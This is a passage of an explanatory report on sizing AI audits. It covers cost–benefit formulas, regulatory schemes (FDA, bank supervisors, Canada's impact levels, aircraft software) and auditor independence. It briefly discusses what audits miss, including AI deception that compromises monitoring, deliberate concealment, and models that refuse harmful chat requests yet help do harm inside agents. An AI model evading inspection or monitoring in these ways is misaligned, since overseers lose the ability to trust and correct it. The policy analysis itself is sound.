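An obvious objection to these calculations is that nobody knows p or L. Raiffa and Schlaifer defended using personal judgements for them. They thought that decisions under uncertainty remain essentially arbitrary unless people state their probabilities and preferences as numbers. In their view, statisticians who decided by fixed levels such as .05 and .95 treated these numbers with superstitious awe. But Raiffa and Schlaifer recommended formal analysis only for the parts of a problem where the decision-maker believes it will be worthwhile.

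The amount of labour is not very sensitive to these guesses. If a company guesses that $100 billion is at stake when the truth is $10 billion, it buys 173 person-years instead of 58 and ends up $18 million worse off than if it had guessed correctly. If it makes the opposite mistake, it buys 58 instead of 173 and is $84 million worse off. Both losses are small relative to the stakes, and guessing too high costs less than guessing too low. Close to the threshold, though, an error of this size can determine whether the company does an audit.

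Errors in T matter more, because the best amount of labour can change almost in proportion to T. Auditors can estimate T in the auditing game by recording how long they take to find planted faults.

The results of past audits would give better estimates of p. If auditors with a detection rate of 50% found serious faults in five models out of 100, the true number would probably be about ten. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah also hoped that safety might follow a scaling law, a regular relationship between a model's size and how it behaves. If so, researchers could estimate a model's risk before building it. Early audits are worth more than the formula suggests because they also inform decisions about later models.

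### Losses too large to price

Some researchers worry that an AI system could cause human extinction. Even a loss of that size does not justify an unlimited number of auditors under the formula. If we value the loss at $100,000 trillion and leave the other numbers unchanged, with T at 50, the best amount of labour is only 864 person-years.

With a loss that large and a ceiling of 50%, even a clean report from an unlimited audit leaves a 0.5% chance of the fault and an expected loss of $500 trillion. No plausible benefit from one model would outweigh that. Someone who accepted these numbers would not release the model whatever the auditors reported, so the audit would be worth nothing for that decision. They would do better to look for methods with a much higher ceiling, or for ways to make the fault less likely.

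The audit would be worth far more than its cost, however, if the developer planned to release the model anyway but might stop if auditors found the fault. It would take 864 person-years, cost $216 million and prevent about $400 trillion of expected losses.

One can also object to putting any price on extinction. The formula assumes that people can add up all the consequences in one unit, and that a loss a thousand times larger is exactly a thousand times worse. Raiffa and Schlaifer claimed only that this is a good approximation in many practical problems, and extinction is unlikely to be one of them because nobody would survive to recover from it.

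Howard dealt with a similar difficulty by imagining an offer of $1,000 to swallow a pill with a one in 10,000 chance of killing you. In his view, a person can sensibly put a price on such a small risk, even if life is infinitely valuable in a moral sense. But the model in Howard and Matheson also includes a maximum acceptable probability of death. A society could treat extinction the same way by limiting its probability instead of putting a price on the loss. If the limit were 0.1% and a model started with a 1% chance of a fatal fault, a clean report could meet the limit only if auditors had a detection rate of about 90%. If the detection rate could not exceed 50%, no amount of labour would be enough.

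### Rivals that will not wait

A developer may argue that if it waits, a competitor will release an equally dangerous model first. In the formula, this reduces the loss that an audit can avoid. If there is a 50% chance that a rival would cause the same harm anyway, stakes of $10 billion become $5 billion, and the best amount of labour falls from 58 person-years to 23. At 80%, the stakes fall to $2 billion, and the audit is not worth doing.

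The objection is weaker if developers share what they learn. Companies train similar models on similar data, so a fault in one model may be a reason to look for it in another. If a finding leads three companies to repair their models, it prevents more harm than a calculation for one company includes. The objection also does not apply to a rule that makes all competitors wait.

Competition creates a further problem, which oil companies discovered when they bid for drilling rights. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, in a study reprinted by Howard and Matheson, explain that the winner of an auction is usually the company that most overestimated the oil's value. In a simple example, the oil is worth 1 and each company bids its own estimate, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The estimates are right on average, but with six bidders the winner pays 1.71 on average.

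The same reasoning can apply to developers. Suppose six of them have equally risky models and each estimates the risk independently, with errors of the same kind. The lowest of the six estimates will average only 29% of the true risk, and the developer that made it is likely to release its model first. In practice the estimates would probably not be fully independent, because developers use many of the same tests and may all be too optimistic or too cautious together. But to the extent that their errors differ, a race to release makes an outside audit more useful to society, even though it also makes each developer less willing to wait for one.

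### False confidence

A clean report can do harm if people read too much into it. A company might remove the human checks on a model's decisions, or customers might start using the model for more dangerous work. Any fault the auditors missed will then cause more damage than it would have without the audit.

Suppose that false confidence increases the loss from a missed fault by a fraction k. Before costs and false alarms, the audit does more good than harm only if:

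d·q > (1 − d)·k

The 58 person-year audit in the earlier table has a detection rate of 34%, and the company acts on 80% of its findings. The audit does net harm if k is more than about 42%. If false confidence doubled the loss from a missed fault, the audit would prevent $28 million of expected losses and add $66 million. With a detection rate of 80%, the loss from a missed fault would have to more than quadruple before the audit did net harm.

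An audit can do harm if people read too much into a clean report. Raiffa and Schlaifer's definition leaves out this danger because information cannot make decisions worse on average for people who interpret it correctly. After a clean report from the 58 person-year audit, the chance of a fault falls only from 1% to 0.66%, which is little reason to remove any safeguards. If auditors expect the company to advertise a weak audit as proof that its model is safe, they may do more good by refusing the job.

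## How laws and standards match scrutiny to the importance of a decision

Regulators usually sort AI systems into a few levels of importance and expect more evidence at the higher ones. They rarely put a price on a fault or estimate its probability. Some rules depend on the decision a model will inform, and others on the company that built it.

### Evidence about drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a method for deciding how much evidence a drug company should provide about an AI model it relies on. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) bases the risk of using a model on two factors, which the company rates separately. Model influence is how much the model's output counts compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how much harm a wrong decision could do and how likely that harm is. An increase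 in either factor raises the risk.

In one of the FDA's examples, an experimental drug can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after taking it. The company now wants to use a model to predict each participant's risk from lab results and other baseline data, so that those at low risk can go home. Model influence is high because nothing else informs the choice. The consequence is also high because someone who has the reaction at home may not get treatment in time, so the overall risk is high.

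As an invented example of how the ratings work, suppose that 20 of 1,000 participants would have the reaction, and that the model sends 800 people home, including two of the 20. If a doctor who hasn't seen the model's predictions also assesses the 800 and keeps one of those two in hospital, the expected harm halves, although the model is no better and the reaction is no milder. In the FDA's terms, model influence has fallen and decision consequence has stayed the same. In the net-value formula, L has halved. At 15 minutes per participant, the doctor's work takes 200 hours and costs about $28,000 at the auditors' rate, and the company has to pay for it again in the next trial.

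The FDA's other example is a system that checks from images whether vials of Drug B contain the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from every batch, so the model's influence is low and the overall risk is medium. Treating the influence as low is reasonable only if the sample would reveal the model's mistakes. A sample of 50 vials (an invented figure) would almost certainly reveal the problem if half the vials were underfilled, but if one in 10,000 were underfilled, the sample would include an underfilled vial only about 0.5% of the time.

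A higher risk means stricter performance targets, closer oversight and more documentation. The FDA may request very little information about a low-risk model and everything on its list for a high-risk one, including the model's architecture, parameters and the data that went into it. The FDA does not set a number of hours or reviewers. Its risk rating leaves out any risk "intrinsic to the model", so a simple formula and an opaque network would get the same rating if they did the same job.

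The FDA published the method in January 2025 as a draft whose recommendations are not binding. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described it as a draft in June 2026.

### Models in banks

US bank supervisors consider the model itself as well as its use. In April 2026, they replaced guidance from 2011. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a model's inherent risk depends on its complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. Its materiality depends on exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects, and on purpose, such as whether the bank uses it to meet a regulatory requirement. Very roughly, inherent risk corresponds to p in the net-value formula and materiality to L.

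A bank may only need to list an immaterial model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it important. More material models warrant more rigorous oversight, so the same model can need different amounts of work at different banks. Suppose one bank uses a credit model for $20 million of loans and another uses it for $20 billion. If there is a 1% chance of a fault that would cost 1% of the loans' value, the expected loss is $2,000 at the first bank and $2 million at the second. Even a perfect audit would be worth only about 14 hours of labour to the first bank, but about eight person-years to the second.

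The Federal Reserve recommends that each bank validate the products it buys, but acknowledges that vendors may not disclose their code or data. An audit that the vendor arranged for all its customers could be more thorough and save each bank from repeating the same work.

The Federal Reserve also recommends "effective challenge", in which experts examine a model critically. The experts need independence, technical knowledge and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. The last condition concerns q, the chance that someone acts on a finding.

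The guidance is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It also excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and AI agents, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. Banks have to work out their own controls for these systems, which are among the hardest to audit. When the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued the guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve and a third agency, it also withdrew several older documents. These included a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

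### Canada's impact levels

Canadian federal departments must calculate a score before they use an automated system to make or support a decision about a member of the public. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* contains 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The percentage score determines which of four impact levels the system is assigned. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains what outside review each level requires.

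| Impact level | Score | Typical effects of a decision | Review before launch | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | None | No special approval |
| 2 | 26–50% | Probably reversible and short-term | At least one expert | No special approval |
| 3 | 51–75% | Hard to reverse and ongoing | At least one expert | Head of the department |
| 4 | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | At least two experts, who produce two independent reports | Treasury Board |

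The typical effects and approvals come from the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government has since revised. That version also required a person to make the final decision at levels 3 and 4.

The score measures much more than the importance of the decision. Questions about the data are worth up to 55 points, those about the impact up to 52, and the one about the type of decision up to eight. A system with the maximum score for decision and impact and no other points would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, and reach only level 2. A system with no points for decision or impact but the maximum for everything else would score 64% and reach level 3. Real systems are unlikely to be so extreme, but the examples show that messy data can lead to more review than grave consequences can.

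A department can also lower its risk score by 15% if it earns at least 80% of the points available for consultation and other protective measures. A system with 130 points would then fall from 77% to 65%, and from level 4 to level 3, so it would need one expert instead of two.

Under the instructions, departments that do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. Ignorance therefore makes a system look safer, though it should usually be a reason to investigate further. At levels 2 to 4, an outside reviewer checks the answers and, if they contain discrepancies, pauses the review until the department has dealt with them. But a system placed at level 1 because the department knew too little about it gets no outside review.

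Reviewers normally need at least five years of relevant experience. The Government of Canada suggests allowing time for the review, for example one to three months. Three months of full-time work would cost $62,500 for one expert and $125,000 for two. The real figures may be much lower, because reviewers mostly assess documents and don't have to reproduce the system's results. They should have access to the model "where possible". The department must publish the review or a summary before launch, but it can reject the recommendations if it explains why.

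Under the formula in "When an audit is worth its cost", the best amount of labour rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in the stakes, so doubling the number of experts could be enough for an irreversible decision. If T were 0.1 person-years for a simple government system, that increase would be 0.23 person-years, or nearly three months. Adding one full-time expert for three months would be about right for stakes ten times as large. Canada requires no review at level 1, which also fits the formula, because an audit is not worth starting if the stakes are low enough.

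### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, and his co-authors proposed auditing AI companies at one of four AI Assurance Levels. The levels describe how confident people can be in an audit's conclusions. The researchers call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Time | Access | What auditors could still miss | Estimated cost |
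|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outputs from several versions of a system and a few internal documents | Hidden systems, deliberate concealment and abilities that are hard to elicit | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, safety documents, samples of logs and staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
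| 3, high | Several years | All models, their training data and any process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring or the hardware supply | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Completely new ways of evading inspection | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust. At level 2, they repeat some of the company's tests and look for differences between its policies and its practice. At level 4, they should be able to detect deliberate cheating, which might allow countries to verify a treaty. In January 2026, Brundage and his co-authors considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if large investments began soon.

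If all the money went on labour, a level 1 audit would take 1.2 to 2.4 person-years and a level 2 audit at least four. Olah's 1,000 people would cost $250 million a year, enough for 417 to 833 level 1 audits. At level 3, auditors would also do "comprehensive interpretability research" on the company's models. The estimated few million dollars a year could not pay for an exhaustive audit like the one in "How the labour grows with the size of the model", which would cost $1.3 billion for a single model. Either the research would cover much less than the whole network, or the estimate is far too low.

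Auditors would examine the company as a whole because a correct finding about one system can give a false impression of the overall risk. They might approve the main product while a less visible internal model with more permissions posed a greater danger. The company might loosen a safety filter after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat could still help to do harm as part of a larger agent. Thieves could also copy the model's parameters from a poorly protected server and run it without safeguards, even if the public product were secure.

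Brundage and his co-authors want audit conclusions to lapse when something important changes. They suggest reviewing slow-changing matters, such as how managers make decisions, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would continuously monitor the model's behaviour. These measures would help keep audits up to date, but there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to require a new review.

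The levels do not specify how much scrutiny a particular decision deserves. Brundage and his co-authors recommend level 1 as a minimum for models no more than a year behind the best, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, but leave the choice of level open in other cases. A hospital that wanted to use one of these models for a single grave decision would still have to work out whether the company's audit covered the relevant faults.

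### State laws and a voluntary accord

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. A developer's size is only a rough guide to the stakes, since a small company's model can also be used to make grave decisions. Audits done equally often can also differ greatly in depth. An annual audit could be done by one person in a week, which is about 0.02 person-years of labour, or by 50 people in six months, which is 25 person-years. If a company updated its model every week, a yearly audit would examine one version in 52.

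In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about auditors. According to Jefferson Public Radio, SB 813 sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and AB 1405 creates the state's registry of evaluators. The laws should make it easier to find out who is qualified, but a registry does not determine how many evaluators should examine a model or for how long. Newsom also asked a group of experts whether the state should define an adequate audit, which suggests that the two laws do not define one.

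President Donald Trump presented a voluntary accord to technology executives at the White House later that month. According to CNBC (2026), it is one page long and encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Trump called it "morally binding". CNBC reports that companies' plans to bring in evaluators had not specified who would pay them, what they could see or whom they would report to. A company could therefore follow the accord with anything from a brief visit by evaluators to a permanent on-site team.

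In July 2026, two members of Congress, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which provides for a federal system of independent verification organisations like California's. OpenAI supports that part of the bill and has said it would prefer a federal requirement to separate state ones.

Canada's rules come closest to specifying how much labour a review requires, because they set a minimum number of experts. But they don't say how long each expert must spend, which could be a day or three months. The proposed assurance levels give typical durations and access, but companies don't have to follow them.

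### How aircraft software sets the depth of testing

Aircraft software has had a more exact system for years. DO-178C, a standard that aviation regulators accept, assigns each program a level based on the worst outcome its failure could cause. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet and how many of those require a check by someone other than the author of the work.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives with an independent check | How thoroughly tests must cover the code |
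|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Each condition must independently change the outcome |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Each decision must go both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Each statement must run |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

Level A has only 15% more objectives than level C, but six times as many require an independent check. The depth of testing also increases. Suppose a program deploys the spoilers, which are panels that slow the aircraft after landing, if the pilot has armed them and either the wheels are on the ground or someone has pressed an override switch. One test in which the spoilers deploy runs the statement that deploys them, which is enough at level C. Level B also needs a test in which they stay retracted. Level A needs at least four tests:

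| Armed | Wheels on the ground | Override | Spoilers deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | No | No |

Comparing the first and third rows shows that the wheels alone can change the outcome. The second and third rows show the same for the override, and the first and fourth for arming. Showing this for each of n conditions takes at least n + 1 tests, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

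Engineers can estimate the labour from the code, although the standard does not set a number of hours. Suppose a program contains 10,000 decisions like this one, each needs its own tests, and each test takes an hour to write, run and check. Testing then takes 5.6 person-years ($1.4 million) at level C, 11 person-years ($2.8 million) at level B and 22 person-years ($5.6 million) at level A. These figures are illustrative, and in practice one test often covers several decisions.

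Auditors of a neural network have no equivalent measure of when they have done enough. Processing a single photograph uses all the arithmetic in InceptionV1, so one test would satisfy the rule for level C while revealing little about the network. Treating each neuron as an on-or-off decision doesn't solve the problem, because faults may depend on combinations of neurons, and 10,000 neurons have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations. A regulator could instead require auditors to find a certain share of planted faults, with a higher share for more dangerous uses. This would set a standard for thoroughness without prescribing hours, though the usual caution about planted faults would apply.

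### Would auditors compete on safety or on price?

Fathom, a policy nonprofit, has proposed a market for audits in which the government would set safety standards and license private organisations to check whether developers met them. Taking part would be voluntary, and certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits. An organisation that failed to uphold the standards could lose its licence.

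In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl argues that independent AI auditors would do the minimum the government required and compete on speed and cost. He compares them to the credit rating agencies that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks combined loans into packages and paid the agencies to rate them. If an agency's employee thought a package didn't deserve the highest rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government certification, but any penalties would come years later and be too small to threaten them, whereas being strict would have lost them business immediately.

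Scholl mentions that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX faced a fine of $745,000. Suppose an AI auditor earned $1 million a year from a client that would leave after an unfavourable report. If a lenient report had a 5% chance of leading to that fine, the expected fine would be about $37,000. At the same 5% chance, the fine would have to exceed $20 million to outweigh even one year's fees.

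Customers don't necessarily correct the problem. Someone who buys a building wants it to meet the fire code because they suffer if it burns down. But Scholl thinks some buyers of AI would prefer lightly audited models with more features, since much of the harm could fall on other people.

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, shares the worry about incentives but thinks licensing is the answer. He told CNBC that without government oversight, auditors could come to depend on the large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Losing a licence would be much worse than a fine. If an auditor earned $10 million a year and expected to stay in business for ten years, a 5% chance of losing its licence would cost it $5 million on average, five times the yearly fee it might lose by being strict.

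That works only if auditors believe the government would revoke the licence. Scholl says that governments have deliberately avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few are left. The same could happen with AI auditors, who are scarce. A larger profession would make the threat more credible, because other auditors could take over the work, but it would also make it easier for developers to find a lenient one.

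One remedy is to assign auditors at random, as people also suggested for rating agencies. Scholl objects that this would remove the competition that is supposed to encourage better methods. But the government could give auditors who found more planted faults a higher chance of being assigned work, so auditors would still compete on their detection rates. Because the developer would no longer choose the auditor, an auditor would gain nothing by being lenient.

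*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends other protections, such as a waiting period before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than about 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay below 15%, which may be difficult because there are so few leading developers. The paper also proposes a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal.

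### Who pays

Even an auditor who takes no money from a developer may hesitate to offend it. CNBC reports that METR accepted no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but METR still needed OpenAI's permission to see the transcripts. California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both of the state's new laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that some evaluators are careful about what they say about a company because they hope it will invite them back. The researchers who signed the 2026 letter on standards for evaluators want companies to give several groups of evaluators the same access as internal safety staff and leave them in full control of what they publish.

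A developer's employees may also be afraid to talk to auditors. OpenAI recently dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, auditors who depend on interviews will learn less if employees think speaking openly could get them fired.

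These problems could get worse as companies start to embed evaluators, who would work inside a developer instead of visiting for a few weeks. Anthropic is paying directly for staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards and its models' behaviour. METR and other nonprofits plan to fund their own trials at Anthropic. OpenAI said in early October 2026 that it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled way to fund this work, and thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a shared pool.

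A small levy on AI companies could fund such a pool. If their combined revenue were $100 billion, a figure chosen only for illustration, a levy of 0.25% would pay for Olah's 1,000 people. Developers would still bear the cost, but none of them could stop paying an auditor over an unfavourable report. *Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests that insurers could pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage expects insurers to create demand for audits even without new laws. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, he thinks they may require an independent evaluation before covering AI developers or businesses that rely heavily on AI.

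Financial independence from developers would not make auditors thorough. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only because the law requires it. A poorly designed requirement could also make it harder for auditors to persuade companies to make deeper changes.

California's expert group will recommend whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to accept embedded evaluators and whether the state should set standards for an adequate audit. Its report is due in November 2026 and was not available in early October.
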